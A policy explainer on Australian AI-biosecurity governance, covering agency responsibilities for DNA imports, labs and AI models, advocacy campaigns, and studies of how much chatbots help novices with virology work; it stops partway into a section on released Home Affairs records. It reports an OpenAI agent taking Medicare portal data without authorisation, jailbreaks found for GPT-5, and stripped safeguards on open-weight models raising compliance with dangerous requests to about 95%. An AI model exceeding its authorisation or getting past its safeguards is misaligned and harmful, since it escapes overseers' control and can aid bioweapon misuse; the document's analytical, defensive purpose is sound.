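# AI and biosecurity policy in Australia: who is responsible, what is missing and what advocates have asked for

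## AI, biosecurity and the terms Australian policy uses

Australia has no single policy on the risk that someone uses artificial intelligence to make or spread a dangerous organism. It has a border law about pests and diseases, and a gene technology law about genetically modified organisms. Since December 2025 it has also had a National AI Plan. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on risk, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that each agency remains responsible for AI harms in its own field.

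Suppose a person in Australia with some laboratory training asks an AI model about virology and gets good answers, including advice on what to try when an experiment fails. The person then sends a genetic sequence to a company overseas, which builds the DNA and posts it. The parcel enters Australia under an import permit, and the person starts work in a laboratory. Nearly everyone who does this is an ordinary researcher. Synthetic DNA helps scientists develop vaccines and improve crops, as the signatories of an open letter to the agriculture minister acknowledged in May 2026 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources 2026, later released under freedom of information law). But the same material could help someone build a pathogen, and it can be hard for others to distinguish that person from an ordinary researcher.

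A government could intervene at five points along that path: the model, the order, the border, the laboratory and the response if something goes wrong.

The government could require AI developers to test their models for dangerous biological knowledge and block certain answers. Australia does not yet oblige developers to do either, though in November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate duties for the companies behind the most capable models. When someone orders DNA, the supplier can check the requested sequence and the customer. The supplier in this case is a foreign company, so the government cannot easily inspect it, but it can set conditions for importing the parcel. The Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry (DAFF) publishes import conditions and handles permits through its Biosecurity Import Conditions system, BICON. The letter's signatories argue that existing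 law allows a permit condition limiting imports to suppliers that check their orders.

The main law governing laboratory work is the Gene Technology Act 2000. According to officials' notes, which the Department of Home Affairs released with heavy redactions, the Act covers defined activities with genetically modified organisms, the accreditation of organisations and the certification of containment facilities, but does not regulate specific materials, actors or laboratories. The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework is the overarching policy for responding to crises of all kinds. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expects it to guide the handling of major AI incidents too, while the government considers how AI harms fit under it.

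Commentators disagree about where to put the most effort. Muhammad Amir, a PhD researcher at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology* that AI design tools spread beyond any regulator's reach, whereas a government can still enforce checks on the suppliers and machines that turn a sequence into physical DNA. *AI, Bioterrorism and the Urgent Need for Australian Action* (Homeland Security News Wire, November 2024) also favoured controlling the supply of genetic material rather than the AI. *As AI Worsens WMD Threat, Australia Must Lead Response* (same outlet, August 2025) treated mandatory rules for AI developers as the minimum. The case for physical controls is strongest when anyone can download the model, because no company can then refuse to give the user an answer. It is weaker when a laboratory owns a machine that makes DNA,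 since that laboratory need never order DNA from a supplier.

### The vocabulary

Biosecurity means protection against harmful organisms. In Australian law, these are mainly pests and diseases that enter the country or spread within it, but people who write about AI usually also mean the deliberate misuse of biology. Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release in legitimate work. For example, it is a biosafety failure if a researcher catches the virus she studies, and a biosecurity failure if someone orders that virus's genes to hurt people.

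Synthetic nucleic acids, or "synthetic DNA" for short, are DNA or RNA that a company or a machine makes to order from a written sequence. A sequence of concern is one that could contribute to making a dangerous pathogen or toxin. In screening, the supplier checks an order for such sequences and checks the customer's identity and purpose. A benchtop synthesiser is a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier.

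A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, answers questions on almost any subject, and its biological risk lies in the explanations and advice it gives. A biological AI tool is a specialised model trained on biological data. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, has predicted the structure of nearly every known protein. Newer tools can design proteins and genetic sequences from scratch, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs article. Roughly, a chatbot helps a person who does not know what to do next, while a design tool helps a person who knows but could not work out the sequence by hand. "Uplift" is the usual term for how much better someone performs a task with AI than with other available resources, such as textbooks and a search engine.

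A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and run it without the developer's supervision. The developer then has no account to suspend and no log of what users ask. Chatbots and biological tools can both be open-weight.

The official description of "frontier AI" is "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", as quoted by the Associated Press in Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. A small protein-design tool may well not fit that description, even if the proteins it designs are dangerous. The government has not yet set the thresholds that would settle whether it does, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

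### Why Australian biosecurity is mostly about farms

The Constitution of 1901 gives the federal parliament power over quarantine, which it used to pass the Quarantine Act 1908. Australia is an island that exports a lot of food and is free of many pests and animal diseases that affect farmers elsewhere. The quarantine system was meant to keep them out, mainly through inspections at ports and airports. The Biosecurity Act 2015 replaced the 1908 Act, and the agriculture department kept the main role. The new Act also covers human health, and the government used its health powers during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the Act's core idea is still recognisably quarantine. Under the Act, a biosecurity risk is the chance that a pest or disease will enter, establish itself or spread, together with the harm it would do.

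Deliberate misuse does not fit well with the idea of biosecurity as quarantine. Quarantine officers check what a consignment might be carrying, but a tube of synthetic DNA usually carries no pest or disease, and a fragment of DNA is not alive and will not spread on its own. Whether it is dangerous depends on its sequence and on what the person who ordered it intends to do with it. Border controls also do not address DNA made in Australia.

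The Act still fits in part, because it sometimes covers the importer as well as the import. Its "fit and proper person" test, for example, is a background check on permit applicants. The signatories of the May 2026 letter, which was written to persuade a minister, go further. They note that Australia has committed to reducing biosecurity risk to a very low level and conclude that, on their reading of the Act, officers now have reasonable grounds to treat unscreened synthetic DNA as an unacceptable risk.

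David Kainer, a computational biologist at the University of Queensland, has warned that someone could misuse the AI methods of plant science to design pathogens that attack crops. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao included his warning in *AI让生物武器更易研发* ("AI makes bioweapons easier to develop"), its account of a report by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC). Such an attack would clearly fall within the agriculture department's traditional responsibilities.

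### Who can decide what

Australia is a federation in which the national government, known as the Commonwealth, may legislate only on the subjects that the Constitution gives it. The states keep most of the rest, including public hospitals and most policing. The Commonwealth's subjects include quarantine but not gene technology or AI, so national schemes in those two fields have to rest on other Commonwealth powers or on the states' cooperation. The Gene Technology Act, for instance, works together with state legislation. The government intended to seek approval for its planned AI standards from state and territory leaders at National Cabinet, where they meet the prime minister, according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*.

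A department works for a minister, who sits in parliament and answers to it. Four departments matter most here:

- DAFF, under the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, runs import controls.
- The Department of Home Affairs leads national security policy on AI.
- The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) leads on the National AI Plan.
- The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has housed an Office of AI since 15 July 2026, whose task, on the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page, is to coordinate the design and legislation of the new AI standards.

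Officials from several agencies also meet in a group on synthetic biology and AI. Greg Sadler, who runs the advocacy charity Good Ancestors, calls it the Synthetic Biology and AI Protection Security Effort (SYNAPSE) and says DAFF and Home Affairs co-chair it. He gives this account in the charity's press release, *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (EIN Presswire, 2026).

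A statutory regulator, unlike a department, is an office that Parliament creates through an Act, which also sets out its powers. One example is the Gene Technology Regulator, whose staff make up the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR). The Director of Biosecurity is also a statutory position, but the head of a department, DAFF, holds it. Advocates campaigning over DNA imports wrote to the minister, but the Director has the power to set permit conditions.

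The Australian AI Safety Institute is a branch of DISR that monitors and tests advanced AI and advises other agencies. People often confuse it with the UK AI Security Institute. Ministers announced the Australian institute on 25 November 2025, in the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025). Amir puts its funding at $29.9 million. The institute is not a regulator and has no authority to delay or refuse a model's release, and Amir objects that testing does not constrain risk unless the body doing it has that authority.

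Much of the confusion about what Australia "has" comes from mixing up plans and laws. A policy plan states what ministers intend. It binds no company, and ministers can change it without a vote. A law needs the approval of both houses of parliament, and a regulator or a court can then enforce it. For example, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) reported that the government stopped work on ten mandatory AI guardrails, which former industry minister Ed Husic had proposed, when it released the National AI Plan. The announcement of November 2026 is also still a plan, with no draft bill and no start date. A permit condition has features of both. It binds importers, but officials can impose it under an Act that parliament has already passed, which is much of its appeal to advocates.

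Parliamentary committees can only make recommendations. A Senate committee on AI delivered its final report in November 2024, and the government did not table a response until 1 April 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026). A later committee, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, wrote to the prime minister on 12 October 2026. Its letter called for monitoring of the risk that people use AI to develop biological weapons, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relayed an ABC report. The committee's final report followed with 46 recommendations, none of which changes current law, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

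### The advocates

Good Ancestors is the most active group on this subject. Its *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* describes the group as an Australian charity that works on long-term outcomes through practical policy recommendations. Its chief executive, Sadler, spent 15 years in the Australian public service, including work on counter-terrorism and the COVID-19 response, according to the charity's Manifund fundraising page, *Good Ancestor Australia again*. Some of its money comes from abroad. Open Philanthropy's *Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* records that the American grantmaker recommended two grants to the charity, totalling $582,000 over two years, under a programme on risks from advanced AI. Good Ancestors also works on issues other than biosecurity, and in May 2026 it was sending officials a proposal on copyright and AI training.

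Good Ancestors coordinates the campaign Australians for AI Safety (*Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*). Before the 2025 federal election, the campaign asked for an AI safety institute and an Australian AI Act. In support of the institute, it cited the Seoul summit of May 2024, where Australia had joined a commitment to "create or expand AI safety institutes". The campaign said that by March 2025 Australia was the only signatory without one (EIN Presswire, *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*, 2025). Its website also hosts the May 2026 letter on DNA imports.

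Global Shield Australia is the local arm of Global Shield, an international group that lobbies governments to reduce the risk of global catastrophes. Its director, Devon Whittle, signed the letter, and Sadler sits on a board or advisory board of Global Shield. Because of these overlaps, the same request from Good Ancestors, Australians for AI Safety and Global Shield does not represent three independent opinions.

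Two academics, Brendan Walker-Munro and David Heslop, also signed the letter. Walker-Munro, an associate professor at Southern Cross University who researches security, holds that AI is weakening the barrier of expertise that used to limit misuse. According to Lianhe Zaobao, he also insists that having a recipe is not the same as having the practical skill to follow it. Heslop, an associate professor at the University of New South Wales, is a medical doctor who works on public health. He regards AI companies' safeguards as only a first line of defence, and wants laws to back them up and tighter control of laboratory materials and equipment.

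### Main events, 2024 to 2026

- May 2024: At the AI summit in Seoul, Australia joins a commitment to create or expand AI safety institutes.
- 25 November 2025: The government announces the Australian AI Safety Institute.
- 2 December 2025: The government releases the National AI Plan and pauses work on mandatory guardrails.
- 4 May 2026: More than 125 people sign the open letter on screening imported DNA.
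- 18 June 2026: An OpenAI agent takes information without authorisation from a Medicare statistics portal, as Boston 25 News reported.
- 15 July 2026: The government promises Australian Standards for AI, in a release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*.
- 12 October 2026: The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence sends its early advice to the prime minister.
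- 10 November 2026: The government announces that it will legislate duties for frontier AI companies and propose a regulator to enforce them.

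## Judging how much AI raises the biological risk

The people who wrote to the agriculture minister in May 2026 thought AI had raised the biological risk enough to need new rules. In their letter, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources later released, they argued that building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA used to require knowledge that was rare and hard to acquire, and that AI has removed that constraint.

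Officials have been calmer about the risk. Attendees at an interagency workshop on synthetic biology advised that current regulations "offer a certain level of protection for now" but might need fine tuning, according to notes released by the Department of Home Affairs. The agencies would watch for developments that called for further changes. Redactions hide most of the discussion, so it is hard to tell how much weight officials gave to AI.

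Who is right depends largely on how much uplift AI gives. Researchers have measured it in several ways, with results ranging from no detectable uplift to about fourfold.

### What question tests can show

The letter's signatories relied on the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virology, such as what to do when laboratory work goes wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the test, even in the experts' own specialties.

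This result is impressive, and it shows that chatbots can do more than repeat what is in a textbook. Each question on tests of this kind lists four to ten statements, and the expert or model has to pick out all the true ones. The comparison slightly favours the model, though, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally have more time and would probably ask a colleague first.

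A bigger problem is that an expert has already noticed what went wrong and described it in the right terms before the model gets the question. A beginner may not realise that anything has gone wrong, and may not notice if the model gives a bad answer. The score measures the model's knowledge, but policymakers need to know what a person can do with it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested people, giving 57 novices problems from eight collections of computer-based biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some participants could use several leading AI models of the time, while others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four collections where the researchers also had experts' scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the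 internet.

The study has some weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had AI, which can affect how hard people try. A few found test questions posted online, although the researchers cut one data collection short when this happened. Some of the novices also had experience evaluating and prompting AI models, which most people lack. I would not expect any of this to explain a fourfold difference, but 57 people is a small group, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

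Older studies of written work found much smaller effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically non-significant improvement over the internet. In an exercise at the research organisation RAND, teams planned attacks with or without AI, and the plans did not differ significantly in viability. Better models probably explain part of the gap between these results and the fourfold one, but the tasks also differed, so the gap is not a reliable measure of progress.

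### What happened in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the type of AI behind a chatbot.) Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

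Participants then had eight weeks of four-hour sessions to complete tasks modelled on the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without a teacher. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of the people without it (6.6%) finished the core sequence. So AI did not help on the main measure, which the researchers had registered before the trial started.

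The smaller results suggest AI may have helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it, and they did so about six days earlier. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI hindering people somewhat or making success more than twice as likely.

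So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so "no significant difference" should not be read as "no difference". The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold one, than against a moderate one.

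The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over how the trial was designed or run.

### How both results can be true

AI made novices about four times more accurate on computer-based tasks but did not measurably help them complete laboratory work. Both findings can be true because laboratory work requires more than correct answers.

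In the DNA task, participants had to work out which materials they needed, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents, mistakes an expert might have caught. People with AI submitted their first requests sooner than people without it, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate.

Some of the work also depends on visual and hands-on skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to AI came to think it helped less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

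Novices are also not very good at using AI. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than people using those models, so the people were either asking poor questions or overruling good answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it. More practice might not have helped, since the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least.

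Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and they warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Later models may make fewer mistakes with sequences, which would remove one of the obstacles, and people are getting more used to working with AI. However, the trial made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

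Both studies also concern beginners. The person in the earlier example, who has some laboratory training and wants advice when an experiment fails, might gain more because they can ask a precise question and recognise a bad answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also raises the possibility that uplift depends on what the user already knows. I think the most important gap in the evidence is how much AI helps moderately skilled people, because they may be a more realistic threat than complete novices.

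So the signatories' claim that the knowledge constraint has changed is partly right. They cited the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that general-purpose AI can give expert-level guidance on biological and chemical weapons, including detailed laboratory instructions. The question tests support that finding, but the laboratory trial gives much weaker support to the idea that a beginner can now act on the guidance. The signatories did not cite the trial, which had come out less than three months before they wrote.

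### Developers' warnings and missing safeguards

AI companies have warned that their own models might help people create biological threats. On 1 August 2025 Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach an early alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model would reach the full threshold if it could significantly assist "a low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI warned that GPT-5 might give novices meaningful help that they could not have found elsewhere in creating known biological or chemical threats. Both warnings appear in a 2025 press release from Australians for AI Safety, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*.

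Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with people found notable uplift in tasks about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. They also point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

These warnings are meant to come before anyone has shown that people can actually do harm with a model, so they do not contradict the laboratory trial. A warning shows that the company thought it should start taking precautions. Companies set their own thresholds and assess their own models, and outsiders have limited means of checking either.

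The safeguards on AI models do not always work. Australians for AI Safety quotes the UK AI Security Institute as finding several "jailbreaks", or ways of getting past a model's refusals, for GPT-5. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse, despite the safeguards. The laboratory trial ran its models without the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests, so those filters cannot explain why AI helped so little there.

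Safeguards on open-weight models may not last, because users can remove them. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, describes research in which models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests as released, and with about 95% after the researchers removed the safeguards. In the same research, larger models were more dangerous than smaller ones once the safeguards were gone, so the problem is likely to grow as better models become available for download.

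Most specialised biological AI tools have no safeguards to remove. The May 2026 letter cites a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which found that only 3% of 375 such tools, or about eleven, had any. This percentage is a limited measure of danger because it counts every tool equally, and a tool that predicts the shape of a harmless enzyme may not need a safeguard. A regulator would want to know how many of the few really worrying tools have one, which can't be worked out from the 3% figure.

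Some tools are clearly powerful. The letter's signatories point to one that generated genomes for new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They also mention that researchers have used related techniques to design protein variants that evade the human immune system. Specialists produced these results, and they still had to choose the problem and interpret the output. For now, the results are better evidence of what AI could add to an expert's abilities than of what it does for a beginner.

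### The 64-expert assessment

The main Australian attempt to quantify the risk is the *AI Legislation Stress Test*, which Good Ancestors published in August 2025 and summarised the next month in *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist. The stress test responded to the Productivity Commission's call for an analysis of gaps in existing regulation. Australia has no national risk assessment, so Good Ancestors used the method of the British one.

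Sixty-four experts considered five threats from AI. For each threat, they rated the government's current measures and estimated the chance of at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years and how bad the harm would be if it occurred. Harm is "moderate" from nine deaths or $20 million in economic cost, "significant" from 41 deaths or $200 million, "severe" from 201 deaths or $2 billion, and "catastrophic" at more than 1,000 deaths or $20 billion.

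Biological misuse is not one of the five. It falls under "access to dangerous capabilities", together with cyberattacks and with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The ratings in Good Ancestors' submission were:

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or worse harm likely (at least 55%) | Significant or worse impact if it occurs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unreliable AI agents | 78% | 71% | 48% |
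| AI agents exceeding their authority | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control over an AI system | 93% | 18% | 74% |

For access to dangerous capabilities, 42% of the experts expected a catastrophic impact if the harm occurred, and the panel made this threat its top policy priority.

The Strategist puts the panel's overall estimate for that threat at 40–50% likely within five years, with an impact of 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year. The likelihood applies to moderate harm or worse, which would include a cyberattack that cost $20 million and hurt nobody. The death toll comes from a separate question about severity, where it is an alternative to economic damage. The panel did not say there was an almost even chance of hundreds of Australians dying in a biological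 attack. Multiplying the two numbers would not give an expected number of deaths, and neither can be converted into an estimate for biology alone.

Australians for AI Safety described the experts as coming "from top universities, law firms and AI labs" but did not explain how Good Ancestors had recruited them. Good Ancestors listed the experts' fields as AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. The list does not include biology, which makes the results weaker evidence in a debate about pathogens.

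The report may also over-represent people who were already worried, because they are the easiest for an advocacy group to recruit. Its lead author, Greg Sadler, leads Good Ancestors. Two of the contributors quoted in Australians for AI Safety's press release, Alexander Saeri and Jamie Freestone, later signed the May 2026 letter. The assessment and the letter are therefore not independent pieces of evidence, although that does not make the contributors' judgement wrong.

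Only 18% of the panel thought harm from loss of control was likely, compared with 71% for unreliable agents. Its members did not simply rate every risk as alarming, and they seem unlikely to have been trying to support the most dramatic stories about AI.

A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, offers a partial check. It collected the judgements of 272 international experts through a Delphi process, in which participants typically see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts considered 24 risks and put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for five, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the danger. Dangerous capabilities were among the five, as were weapons and cyberattacks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the participants included academics, policymakers,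 people from AI safety institutes, and staff from banks and other large companies.

This suggests that the Australian result is not just a product of one charity's contact list. But the larger group also consisted of people who work on AI risk, and Saeri works at MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. Those estimates may be right, or people whose job is to think about AI risks may find it hard to give any of them a very low number.

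The laboratory trial also provides a test of expert judgement in biology. In a companion survey, Hong and colleagues asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, how novices would do. They expected 12% to finish with the internet alone and 27% with AI, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. No advocacy group had chosen these forecasters for a report on regulation, yet they overestimated the novices in general and AI's contribution in particular. I think this is a reason to discount the panel's numbers somewhat, regardless of how its members were selected.

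The panel's view that existing measures are inadequate seems more useful to a government than its estimates of deaths, because judging those measures requires knowledge of Australian law and policy, which many of the members had. Good Ancestors' report recommended an Australian AI Act that would make developers assess their models and add safeguards before release. In The Strategist, the organisation's representatives also asked for wider coverage of AI infrastructure under critical infrastructure law, diplomacy to slow the race between the United States and China, and a national institute to test AI, which now exists. They called AI developers "the chokepoint" for many of the threats. The signatories of the DNA letter used the same word for imported genetic material just under eight months later.

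### Skill, equipment and automation

Brendan Walker-Munro, the security researcher at Southern Cross University, distinguishes having a recipe, even a perfect one, from having the skill to follow it. The trial gives his point some support, as only nine of 153 people completed the core sequence despite being given a laboratory, materials and eight weeks. An attacker would have to arrange all of that without attracting attention, and would then face further problems that the trial did not cover.

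Still, practical skill is a less reliable barrier than it sounds. Nine people with very little experience finished, and five of them had no AI. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult because people traditionally learn it by working beside someone who already knows how, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. If people can pick up hands-on knowledge from videos in a few weeks, the need for it protects us less than many experts assumed, and AI is only part of the reason.

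The stronger reply to Walker-Munro is that machines may take over some of the hands-on lab work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with software tools, on tasks that combine biology and programming. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In a separate demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA, one of the tasks people struggled with most in the trial with novices.

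The demonstration covered one procedure in a laboratory that already had the robot, which is far from an automated weapons programme. But Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold once AI connects to tools that automate laboratory work. The Australian Institute of International Affairs says the OECD, which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, has also described the combination of AI, synthetic biology and automation as a serious challenge for biosecurity.

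How much laboratory automation raises the risk depends on who the attacker is. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*, a 2025 article in The Strategist, named terrorist groups, lone actors and doomsday cults as attackers who might benefit from lower barriers. A lone actor is unlikely to own a laboratory robot, but a group with money might own one or include someone who works in a laboratory that has one. Such a group could use the robot for work its members lack the skill to do by hand.

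Someone with instructions for making an organism would still need the DNA, and on this point the two sides of the argument are closer than one might expect. Walker-Munro doubts that instructions are enough, yet he signed the May 2026 letter. These positions are consistent, because the harder it is to get from instructions to an organism, the more sense it makes to control the materials needed along the way.

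## Finding which agency is responsible

Australia has one body that can put conditions on imported DNA and another that regulates laboratory work with genetically modified organisms. The National AI Plan does not make any minister responsible for the whole process, from an AI model's advice to a finished organism, so anyone looking for the responsible agency has to consider each step separately.

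The easiest way to find the responsible agency is to start with what the government would have to control, such as a parcel or a virus, and find the Act of Parliament that covers it. The Act gives powers to a particular office, and the Administrative Arrangements Order, a public document, lists which minister administers which Act. A parcel of synthetic DNA is covered by the Biosecurity Act 2015, so the Director of Biosecurity and the agriculture minister are responsible. A modified virus in a laboratory is covered by the Gene Technology Act 2000, so the Gene Technology Regulator and the health minister are responsible. This method does not yet identify an agency for an AI model, because Parliament has not passed an Act on AI safety.

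The word "lead" causes some confusion. DISR and Home Affairs lead on AI policy in different ways, which means they write advice and call meetings. Home Affairs cannot add a condition to an import permit to address a concern about AI, because the Biosecurity Act gives that power to someone else.

"AI safety" is another term that can be misread, because it can refer to consumer safety. In July 2026 Ayres, Leigh and Charlton, three ministers with industry, Treasury and technology roles, announced AI safety priorities. Albanese and colleagues had promised these as "consumer safety priorities", so the announcement doesn't show that the three ministers are responsible for pathogens.

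| Body | Legal basis | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAFF | Biosecurity Act 2015 | Permits and conditions for importing biological material | DNA made in Australia; AI models |
| OGTR | Gene Technology Act 2000, with state laws | Defined activities with genetically modified organisms; accreditation and containment | DNA orders; AI advice |
| Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, and the Australian Centre for Disease Control | Human health parts of the Biosecurity Act; National Health Security Act 2007; Australian Centre for Disease Control Act 2025 | Human quarantine; facilities that handle listed dangerous agents; disease monitoring and advice | Most DNA imports; AI models |
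| DISR, including the Australian AI Safety Institute | No Act on AI safety | Its own testing of models and advice to other agencies | Whether a company releases a model |
| Home Affairs, including the Australian Border Force | Customs Act 1901; Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | Customs enforcement; infrastructure security; national security policy on AI | Biosecurity permits; laboratories |
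| Defence and its science group | Customs Act 1901; Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 | Exports of listed military and dual-use goods and technology; defence research | Imports; civilian laboratories |
| Foreign Affairs and Trade | Treaties and the government's general power over foreign relations | Diplomacy, including international talks on export controls | Laboratories, suppliers and AI companies |
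| Australian Federal Police | Australian Federal Police Act 1979; Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976 and other criminal laws | Investigation of federal crimes | Permits; routine checks on researchers |
| CSIRO, the national science agency | Science and Industry Research Act 1949 | Its own research and laboratories | Anyone else's |
| Office of AI | No Act; part of the Prime Minister's department | Coordination of the planned AI standards | Enforcement; DNA and laboratories |
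| States and territories | Their own health, biosecurity, police and gene technology laws | Public hospitals, most policing, local disease control | Import permits; foreign suppliers |

The health portfolio is responsible for more of this area than people tend to expect. It covers the Gene Technology Regulator, the scheme for listed dangerous agents and the response to a human outbreak, and the health minister shares responsibility for the Biosecurity Act with the agriculture minister. But most of the public argument about AI and biosecurity has been with the agriculture minister, because the advocates' main request concerns imports.

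Some bodies contribute expertise. CSIRO co-leads a biosecurity research programme with DAFF, according to CSIRO's *Boost for research investment and innovation for Australias biosecurity*. Defence scientists run SABRE, a biotechnology alliance whose focus areas include synthetic biology and biosecurity, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group. The alliance brings together universities, companies, the agriculture department, Border Force, Home Affairs and the military (Defence Science and Technology Group, 2023). Its purpose is to develop useful biotechnology, but it is easy to mistake for a group that controls biological risk because so many of the agencies that do so belong to it.

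### The rule that each regulator handles its own field

The National AI Plan, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, states that agencies and regulators "will retain responsibility" for AI harms "within their respective policy and regulatory domains". They report any gaps they find in the law to the Australian AI Safety Institute. The Institute concentrates on what the plan calls upstream risks, which come from a model's capabilities and the way its developer builds and trains it. It also shares information about downstream harms, which are the effects on people when someone uses a model, but regulators are supposed to deal with those.

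There are good reasons for this rule. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, for example, already oversees AI in medical devices and knows much more about those devices than a new AI agency would. Existing regulators also have inspectors, legal powers and long relationships with the people they regulate. Many of the laws they enforce apply whether or not someone used AI.

The rule works less well when a harm develops across several regulators' fields. A chatbot's advice about virology is not an organism or an import, so neither the OGTR nor DAFF regulates it. The synthetic DNA that arrives later may carry no pest or disease, and the laboratory that receives it may have all its approvals. Each regulator could correctly find that nobody had broken its rules.

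Reporting gaps to the Institute helps only if someone notices them. A regulator can usually tell when its own Act is out of date, but it is less likely to notice a problem that neither its Act nor another agency's covers, and it has little reason to take responsibility for it. The Institute might notice such a problem, since it hears from everyone, but it would then have to persuade a minister to act.

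Every agency could competently review its own law without anyone looking at pathogens. A small dispute over consumer law shows how this can happen. The Treasury reviewed whether consumer protections work for AI products and found that they mostly do. In October 2025 Good Ancestors complained to an assistant minister's office that the review's worked example of AI risk was a robot vacuum cleaner bumping into furniture, in an email released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The complaint was a little unfair, because a review of consumer law ought to discuss household products.

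Good Ancestors had raised the general problem with the same office that August, when it sent its stress test of AI legislation. It said existing regulators could improve the rules in their own areas, but some nationally significant risks from general-purpose AI fell outside every regulator's responsibilities and "would go unmitigated". Nine months later, the open letter to the agriculture minister quoted the plan's rule with approval and called on her to act on it.

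These positions are compatible. DAFF is clearly responsible for imports, so the rule supports asking it to act on them, even if the rule does not work for other parts of the risk. The letter's signatories also sent copies to the prime minister and to the ministers responsible for industry, technology, home affairs, law, health and foreign affairs, so they apparently did not think the agriculture minister could handle everything.

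### The Home Affairs documents

Under freedom of information law, the Department of Home Affairs released 21 pages that give a partial view of how officials discuss the risk among themselves. They include records of a synthetic biology workshop and a later meeting. The meeting record is dated 30 January 2026 and describes the National AI Plan as recently released, so the meeting probably took place in December or January.

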